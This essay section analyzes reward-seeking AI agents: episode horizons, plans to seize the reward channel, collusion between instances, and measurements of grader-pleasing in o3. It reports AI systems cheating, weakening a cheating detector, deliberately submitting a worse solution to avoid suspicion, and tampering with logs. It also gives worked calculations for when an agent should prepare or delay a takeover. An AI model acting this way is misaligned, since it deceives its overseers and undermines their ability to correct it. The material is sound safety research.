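An agent that wants only its own episode's reward needs some idea of what the episode includes. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. An episode need not be a single conversation or work session. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for confessing any cheating, the task and the confession belong to different episodes. If developers score the combined output of many sessions, those sessions form one episode.

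Mallen argues that the danger from such an agent depends on how long it believes its episode is once it has the means to do harm. An agent whose reward arrives after it builds one training environment probably has too few actions to disempower people before then, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode may have enough. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point about clock time: an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no incentive to take over the world unless it can do so in that time.

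An agent can have reason to prepare a seizure even if it thinks its episode is probably short. Suppose a seizure in the running example (r = 0.9, b = 0.8) takes 100 preparatory steps and is certain to succeed. The agent thinks its episode will probably last 20 steps but might last 1,000. If it prepares, it loses 2 points in the short episode and gains 80 in the long one, so it should start preparing if it gives the long episode more than about a 2.4% chance. If the seizure has a 95% chance of success, the threshold rises only to 5.4%. Designers who rely on short episodes therefore need the agent to be quite sure that its episode is short.

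The size of the task may shape this belief. In a later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen contrasts asking a model to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with asking many separate agents for small improvements on small budgets. A model given the first request could infer that it is in one enormous episode. With the smaller tasks, each agent has less to gain from seizing reward, but the agents will also collaborate less well.

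It is less clear what the agent will do if nobody computes a reward during deployment. It might act as though it were still in training, no matter how strong the evidence that it isn't, and assume it is in the most likely training episode. Training may favor this habit, because an agent that wrongly concludes that training is over may try less hard and lose reward. Mallen adds that this pressure could be weak if models never see as much evidence of deployment during training as they do once deployed. An agent without the habit would rely more on its other motives, which could have any horizon.

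The agent could also care about something smaller than an episode. Basic policy gradient training reinforces an action according to its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Mallen describes an agent that wants a high return only for the action it is taking now. If one reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard in training language models, every action has the same return, and this agent behaves just like one that wants reward for the whole episode. The difference matters when the agent considers seizing reward, because a single action is rarely enough, and when the agent chooses later actions it has no built-in reason to raise the return of earlier ones.

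### Reward beyond the episode

A model could instead want reward for every instance that shares its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a March 2026 post that Mallen collaborated on, gives a reason to expect this early in training. The text that models learn from usually treats all copies of an AI as a single being with one name, and developers try to give the AI a consistent character. When the model first pursues reward, it may therefore pursue it for the named model instead of for the current session.

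The evidence that trained agents care about later episodes is weak. In one experiment, researchers produced a model that cheated for reward and asked it to write instructions for a system that would detect cheating. The model weakened the instructions on purpose, although nobody would apply the detector to that episode. This is some evidence that the model cared about later episodes, but the researchers had built it to cheat.

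Ordinary training may do little to stop a model from caring about reward in other episodes. If episodes never affect one another, a model that cares about all of them earns as much in each as a model that cares only about the current one. Caring about other episodes lowers a model's reward only when episodes interact. For example, a model might give up the reward for an honest report by hiding another instance's cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole. If several instances work on shared code and each earns reward for its own part, a model that stops to help the others scores lower.

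The lower scores could narrow the model's concern to the current episode. This would be a small change, because both motives aim at reward and differ only in scope. Or the model could keep its wider goal by learning to act short-sighted during training. That would take an understanding of its own training and enough skill to act on it, which near-future models probably won't have, according to the post. For models that pursue reward for its own sake, the post's estimates are 55% that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they care beyond it and protect that goal, and 20% that they care beyond it without protecting it. These are one researcher's tentative judgments, and they imply a 45% chance that such a model won't have a short horizon.

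Mallen expects models that mainly want short-term success to have weak long-term concerns too. In the running example, when preparing does not reduce the agent's reward and brings a benefit only after the episode ends (b = r), the short-term motive gives no reason to choose either way, so even a very weak long-term motive can determine whether the agent prepares. Mallen also suspects that longer-term goals would tend to prevail during deployment. An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on through memory files or messages, while one that wants only its current reward has no reason to preserve that motive.

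A short-sighted agent might even respond to rewards that somebody decides much later. In a February 2026 post on these *distant incentives*, Mallen argues that whoever ends up in power could use few resources to reward the past actions that helped them. They could change the records of old episodes, as in the earlier worry about BoMAI's stored rewards. They could also simulate the agent's present situation many times and reward the copies that help, which would give an agent that is unsure whether it is a copy a reason to help now.

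How strongly this would affect an agent depends on how much reward it would lose by helping. Suppose ordinary work earns 9 out of a possible 10 points in a ten-step episode. If helping an outsider reduces the score by half a point, and the outsider may later raise it to 10, the agent gains on average only if the chance of that increase is above one in three. If helping doesn't reduce the score, any chance is enough for an exact maximizer. Mallen considers it plausible but quite uncertain that agents would respond to such incentives from someone who never contacted them. Developers might strengthen the tendency if they often revised old rewards and retrained models on them, since the models could learn that a score isn't final when the episode ends.

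### Cooperation between episodes

Instances in several short episodes could together carry out a plan too long for any one episode. If each episode lasts 20 steps, a 100-step preparation takes five episodes. With r = 0.9 and b = 0.8, each of the five earns 16 points instead of 18, and the reward from the seizure goes to later episodes. An instance that cares only about its own episode would join in only if the instance that seizes the channel goes back and raises its score. If the promised score is 20, each instance needs a better than 50% chance that the seizure will succeed and the promise will be kept.

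Once the last instance has control, it gains nothing by keeping the promise. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveler who promises to pay a driver for a lift but has no reason to pay after reaching town. If the last instance raises everyone's score regardless of who helped, each instance would also prefer to free-ride by doing ordinary work and leaving the risk to others.

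Mallen doesn't find these two obstacles very reassuring for an agent that cares only about its current action. Such an agent would later have to reward its earlier actions, but this would take almost no effort once it controls the reward system, so a slight regard for the helpers, or just a habit of making good bargains, might be enough to motivate it. The same seems true of an instance that could reward earlier episodes, and Mallen calls collusion across episodes a serious concern. One ambitious instance could also organize the others by promising them reward, much as the stronger agent does in Cohen's story of the AI guards.

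How developers train the models affects whether such bargains hold. In the comments on *Open Problems with Myopia*, one commenter argues that policy gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in these situations if training includes similar ones. If selection acts on whole policies instead, as in Krueger and colleagues' populations, the commenter expects some collusion. The prisoner's dilemma results fit this prediction, though those agents couldn't exchange messages and had nothing to seize.

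### Acting now or waiting for a better chance

An agent that cares about a long future can wait until an attempt is safer. Suppose an attempt takes no preparation and has a 92% chance of success now, or 99% if the agent first does 100 more steps of ordinary work. Failure brings 0 from then on, and r is still 0.9. With H steps left in its horizon, the agent expects 0.92H from trying now and 0.99H − 9 from waiting, so waiting is better if H is above about 129. An agent with 1,000 steps left waits, because it expects 981 points instead of 920. An agent with 100 steps left tries at once, accepting an 8% chance of failing in front of its operators, because it expects 92 points from trying and 90 from ordinary work.

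The short-sighted agent also has less reason to hide its tampering. If the operators will discover it only after the episode ends, the agent loses nothing it cares about. Mallen therefore expects developers to notice such agents early, perhaps because one blatantly tries to rescue an episode that is going badly.

Developers could look for such agents with what Mallen calls an *honest test*. They truthfully offer a model full control over its own training in an isolated computer system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wants reward only for the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then not deploy it. An agent that wants to influence later events should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it may reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behavior away.

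A failed test is useful only if developers respond well. If they just train the model until it passes, it may learn to disbelieve such offers. They may also end up selecting a model that wants to be deployed and gives up reward now to stay in use. That model would have a longer horizon than the one they started with. Mallen worries that competition will push developers to train until the model passes.

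Concealment doesn't prove that a model is patient, because somebody may check its work before the episode's reward is final. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that cared only about its present score could have reasoned the same way.

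### Measured time preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models trade off time and reward, mostly by adapting tests designed for people. The usual test offers a choice between a smaller amount soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives each option the value λ(t) · r, where r is the amount and λ(t) is the weight given to a delay of t, and assumes that the model picks the option with the higher value. This design has the advantage of separating preference from planning, because the model doesn't have to find a way to get the larger reward.

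*EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The choices imply an annual interest rate. A model that starts choosing to wait one year when the later amount reaches about $110.50 has a rate of 10%, and to be consistent it should start choosing to wait five years at about $165. A second version states the rate that the user wants, which separates models that are impatient from models that can't do the calculation.

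*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely matched how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made such trade-offs. Larger models generally fit this curve better and the geometric one worse. The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays. If two agents both count a reward one year away at half its value, the hyperbolic agent still counts a reward ten years away at 9%, compared with 0.1% for the geometric one. But the shape alone doesn't show how patient a model is, since a hyperbola can also fall steeply at first. Hyperbolic agents can also indefinitely put off a seizure with immediate drawbacks, as in the earlier examples.

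Other results cast doubt on whether most models have a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a smaller, sooner reward of $11 to $80 and a larger, later one of about $25, $55 or $85. A model that discounts normally should wait more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern. The two findings are compatible, because *Utility Engineering* left models with inconsistent curves out of its main analysis.

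Even if a model answers consistently, its answers might reflect people's preferences instead of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports an exchange in which an AI assistant had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier amount that fell from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it had decided, the assistant said that it had no preferences or use for money, and that it had used research on hyperbolic discounting to estimate where a typical person would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence, but this one is plausible because the model's training text includes many descriptions of these experiments.

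*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing behavior. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have a treat at once or a better one if they waited, and analyzes how many simulated minutes pass before a model stops waiting. Unlike a single choice between two amounts, this kind of test could detect a model that plans to wait but later switches to the immediate reward.

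None of these tests involves the reward from a model's own training. A model could advise users to save for retirement and still care only about its score on the current task, so the interest rates these tests measure can't be used as γ in the seizure calculation.

### Measured reward-seeking

The study by Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures how much models care about their scores. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader, the automated process that assigns the score, rewards the intended behavior. So the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's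 leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows whose wishes the model follows.

They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one coding test, the model explicitly promises to be honest and can finish the task only by breaking that promise. Each figure below comes from about 300 trials.

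| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% late in training was close to the model's rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

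The researchers also measured harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership rose during training, though more on some evaluations than others. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat for reward raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

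To check the method, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested and expect the tendency to vary with context.

These results weaken the objection that training never produces agents that pursue reward, but they don't establish the agents' planning horizon. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later list from the same researchers, describes the second kind as pleasing its overseers now to accomplish something else later. Both kinds would break the promise when the grader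 rewards finishing, but the first might care only about the present episode, while the second could be planning years ahead.

The same method might tell them apart if the invented documents differed about when an action raises the score. One copy of the model could learn that the action raises the score for the present task, and the other that it raises only the scores of later tasks. If the model cared only about the present episode, the first copy should take the action much more often than the second.

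## Whether horizons and search will keep growing

Designers who keep an agent's horizon short give up any benefit of a longer one. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that this loss is small. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and that somebody may build an AI with long-term goals. They define a long-term goal as one that needs planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many people. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and picking stocks for next week's return as short-term goals, because people can judge the result on its own merits.

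They argue that for AI to take control, AI with long-term goals would have to beat people helped by AI with short-term goals. That could happen only if, in several key domains, the only powerful AIs were those with long-term goals. They call this condition Hypothesis 2 and illustrate it with two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AIs. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

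### The case for short-term systems

Their main reason is that prediction gets harder the further ahead you look. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin a few days ahead, but the margin shrinks in longer forecasts. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another, so that extra intelligence adds almost nothing to forecasts that look far enough ahead.

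Their evidence about people comes from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They reason that if fast information processing were the key to running a large company, its leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

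The Swedish figures support this only weakly. In his reply to the essay, Paul Christiano pointed out that executives also rely on long experience, that companies don't select them perfectly, and that different mental abilities are only loosely related. The scores also rise with company size, starting at 0.4 standard deviations at firms with 10 to 24 employees.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with weather. Weather stays within a fixed range, so today's measurements eventually stop being useful, but wealth and technology have kept growing, and an early lead in them can last. An agent preparing to seize reward might not need to predict next year in detail if it collects money and access that would help in almost any future.

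Barak and Edelman also think developers may be able to extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system, though Christiano knew of no convincing example. They expect limits on computation to slow any system that tries to improve itself.

They expect training over long spans to be difficult. Suppose reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of 100-step attempts would avoid every dead end, compared with about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps. They therefore predict that developers will train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. Such a system should consistently develop a long-term goal only if that goal is linked to doing well on the short-term objective.

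Barak and Edelman consider an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward for it, so that its later code would pass easily. They think this worry is unfounded because training has taught the system to maximize the reward for each task separately. The MONA programming experiment partly supports them, since the model came to rely on trivial tests only when its test-writing got credit for the later code. Their argument therefore holds only as long as developers keep the rewards separate.

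The essay describes reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, which is now out of date. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. It remains harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Barak and Edelman's argument about long spans would predict.

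### How correcting short-term tampering could lengthen horizons

Christiano agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks, and that a deliberate focus on them could postpone serious trouble. But he thought developers might produce long-term agents without wanting any. His example is a company that needs an AI to write good code:

1. The company can judge the code by reading it along with the AI's explanation, or by running it and watching what happens in the first hour. Running the code is often the better test, so competition pushes the company toward judging outcomes.
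2. Judging outcomes rewards good code. It also rewards code that hides faults, alters the logs or deletes users' complaints.
3. Later the company discovers some of this tampering, perhaps because it talks to users or notices that they aren't coming back. It labels these cases as failures and trains the AI on them.
4. The AI may learn not to tamper. Or it may learn not to tamper in any way that the company would discover later, which requires it to care about a longer period.
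5. The company keeps correcting every failure it can find. In the end, the only failures left are ones it can't correct, for instance because AI systems have permanently taken control.

In this scenario, the company lengthens the optimization horizon by moving the final judgment to a later date, even though nobody wants an AI that plans further ahead. In Camera Dropbox, lengthening the horizon led to more tampering.

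The same thing could happen through selection alone. Christiano imagined that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and the other 95% take every quick chance to tamper. If each round of checks removes half of the short-term systems and none of the others, the long-term systems become the majority after five rounds.

Christiano guessed that tampering had a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He also described a second route to long horizons, in which a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training because good performance keeps training from changing that goal. He gave this a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem soon enough to matter and resisting simple fixes.

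Edelman replied that the first route requires companies to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. Edelman compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or careless accounting. All three harm the company that relies on them, and companies already take costly steps against such risks. Tampering would also have to stay extremely well hidden, and Edelman expected people to discover some of its effects and be alarmed. Edelman found the second route speculative but plausible, and noted that it would have to occur very consistently to establish Hypothesis 2.

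Barak proposed dividing the work among several AIs. One would suggest a feature and name a simple measure that the feature should improve, such as the delay on a website. Others would write the code, test it, release it and evaluate the result, each with its own objective. Barak also doubted that developers should keep training a system on its results after release. Stopping training at release would break Christiano's cycle at the third step, but the company would lose a way to correct problems that appear only in use.

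Christiano expected companies to divide the work this way, partly because they couldn't trust any single system. He compared them to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. The engineers would argue about one another's proposals and devise tests for them, but he was unsure how far this arrangement could scale. If a company noticed a problem later and trained on it, the longer-term goals would return. Another commenter doubted that companies would look beyond the visible fault. If a standard technique makes accounting fraud disappear from the records, each company has a reason to apply it and move on, much as doctors have overused antibiotics.

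Edelman's point about incentives seems strongest for tampering that soon hurts the company's own business. It is weaker for tampering that hurts other people or is discovered years later, because then the company gains by accepting the quick fix.

People can also pursue distant goals with a short-sighted system. They might ask it for a legal plan to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, reward it at once for how good the plan looks, and carry out the steps themselves. The system optimizes only for the immediate rating. This approach reduces the need for long-horizon agents, but it could still put a short-sighted system in charge of a lot of money and computers. The system might then find that it could set its own score within the current episode, even though it had never planned to reach that position.

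### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely followed measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR calls this the "time horizon", but it doesn't measure how much future reward counts in an agent's objective, so *task length* is a less confusing name.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do most of the tasks while METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success against the human time. The 50% task length is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. If it is two hours, the agent succeeds about half the time at software tasks that would take a professional new to the project two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the professional.

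A long task length shows that an agent can do difficult, connected work. It can't distinguish planning far ahead from fixing one fault after another, and it gives no evidence of how heavily the agent weights later reward. An agent trained by MONA with a good enough overseer could complete a week of human work even though its optimization horizon was a single step.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026), describing its expanded task set, reports that it had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

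Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. It estimated that growth was then about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The November figure therefore shows no slowdown yet.

The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a task length of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it warns in the full title of its latest update that AI R&D-relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty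 and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

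Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, most of which a program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

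A 50% success rate is also far below the 90% that a seizure requires in the running example. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks, and its chance of a fatal mistake is the same for each hour of human work. It would then succeed 90% of the time only at tasks of about six hours, and would complete a five-week plan about 3% of the time. But if the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would succeed at 90% of 40-hour tasks in about ten months.

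METR's tasks rarely involve an opponent, so an agent's odds of success would be worse against operators who resist. Still, the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete is hard to reconcile with any fixed limit on the plans agents can find. A thousandfold increase in computation deepens blind search by only a few steps, so most of the progress must come from better knowledge and routines.

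### Episodes and discounting in training

Longer tasks don't necessarily mean longer training episodes. For a language model, a step is usually a single *token*, a word or part of a word. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early version of DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, it limited each answer to 32,768 tokens at first and later to 65,536, according to its 2025 account. A rule-based check scored the finished answer, and every token received the same credit.

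Giving every token the same credit is equivalent to setting γ = 1 within the episode. Even γ = 0.999 would multiply the credit for the first of 65,536 tokens by about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2018 with OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. During training, the company raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward lost half its weight over five minutes instead of 46 seconds.

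Some developers do discount. In 2025 Moonshot trained a web-searching agent, Kimi-Researcher, using a discount factor γ. When a search succeeded, Moonshot multiplied each step's credit by γ once for every step that followed it, which favors short searches. The agent averaged 23 steps per task. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a search that long would get about a third as much credit as the last.

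Without discounting, only the length of the episode limits how far in the future a reward can be and still influence an action. With the running example's r and b, a seizure in an episode of 65,536 steps would be worthwhile after up to 32,767 steps of preparation. Like BoMAI in the sealed room, DeepSeek's model couldn't use those steps to prepare, because nothing in its answer took effect before the check. An agent that can run programs and use the internet during its episode could use them.

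Leading developers rarely publish how long episodes last in their newest training runs. They have reasons to keep episodes short. If an episode lasts a day, each copy of the agent produces only one reward a day, and the developers have to work out which of its many actions led to it. Running thousands of copies in parallel produces more rewards but doesn't make each one arrive sooner. But customers want agents that can finish longer jobs, and developers may move their final checks later for the reason Christiano gave. A trained model's estimate of its episode length may also differ from the length set in training.

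### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

A project can last much longer than any one agent working on it plans ahead. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but the agents had to rewrite the mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of August 7 to August 17. In that time the agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

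The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every theorem in a graph showing which depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, explains that people and agents can work on separate parts of this graph in parallel. An agent could use the graph to decide what to prove next without having to remember everything the others had done.

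The agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem proved, so the project was largely a chain of short tasks. METR counts a thousand independent one-hour problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task. These theorems depended on one another, however, so the project falls somewhere between one long task and a set of short ones.

This weakens the idea that limited search depth keeps an agent from carrying out a long plan. A team of agents can keep a written plan outside any single agent, divide it into subgoals and work on those for days. But the Fermat project was unusually well suited to this approach. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, and the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which part to do next. Lean checked each proof immediately. A wrong attempt wasted only computation, and the failed early efforts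 still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. Agents trying to seize a reward channel would have no such checker for steps that nobody has tried, and one clumsy attempt could end their effort.

The project also gives no evidence about what the agents valued, because an agent that cared only about its current theorem could have done its part just as well.

### More search against a flawed score

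Agents can also spend more computation on one answer. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's ratings, picks the one with the highest score. With a perfect reward model, a larger n could only help, but if the reward model makes errors, a larger n also makes it more likely that the model will overrate one of the answers.

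Suppose the true quality of an ordinary answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores it correctly. One answer in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward model and scores 1.1 despite being worthless.

| Answers sampled (n) | Average measured score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
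| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

The measured score rises with each row of the table, but true quality peaks at about 100 samples. Developers who saw only the measured score would conclude that more search was still helping.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and they trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected answers using a small model and measured true quality with the large one. To express how far selection had moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, they used a distance d, whose square for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. True quality, measured from its starting level, closely followed the curve

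$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at about 1,400 samples, and the whole gain would disappear at about 200 billion. Larger reward models kept more of the gain.

The small reward models in that experiment were never trained on the answers they overrated, so developers who keep retraining their reward models should see a later peak. Changing the search can help too. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sampling can get worse when n is too large. They also designed a more cautious selection method whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

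In *verifier-guided search*, a language model writes a solution in stages, and at each stage the search keeps only the partial solutions rated highest by a *verifier*, a network trained to judge them. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Yu, Li and Wang tested this on school and competition mathematics with two language models. Guided search did better than independent sampling when the number of samples was small. With more samples its lead shrank, and eventually it did worse. The verifiers ranked some wrong paths above right ones, and sometimes the search discarded every path that could have led to the right answer. If the chance of this were 2% at each stage, a ten-stage search would lose all its correct paths about 18% of the time.

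An imperfect verifier can make a search less capable as well as easier to fool. It might also discard the early steps of a plan to seize reward if they look unpromising.

A search can find an answer that the reward model overrates much more easily than a plan to seize reward. The faulty answer needs no preparation and gets its high score as soon as the reward model scores it. The search can also try 100,000 answers without anyone responding to the bad ones. A blind search for a long plan to seize reward may get no sign of progress until the end.

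The two searches also look for different things. A reward model that rates a text gives a high score to whatever resembles a good answer. If the text describes a way to take over the reward channel, its score depends on how the description reads, not on the reward the takeover would bring. An overrated answer also leaves the operators in charge of the channel, so they can correct or replace the reward model, and the language model has gained nothing it would need to guard.

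This separation no longer holds when the search scores actions by their results. Suppose an agent tries thousands of programs on a computer that also holds the grader, and keeps the one with the highest recorded score. A program that rewrites the grader then gets the top score because of what it actually did. If a single program can do this, the search can find it by sampling, just as it finds an overrated answer.
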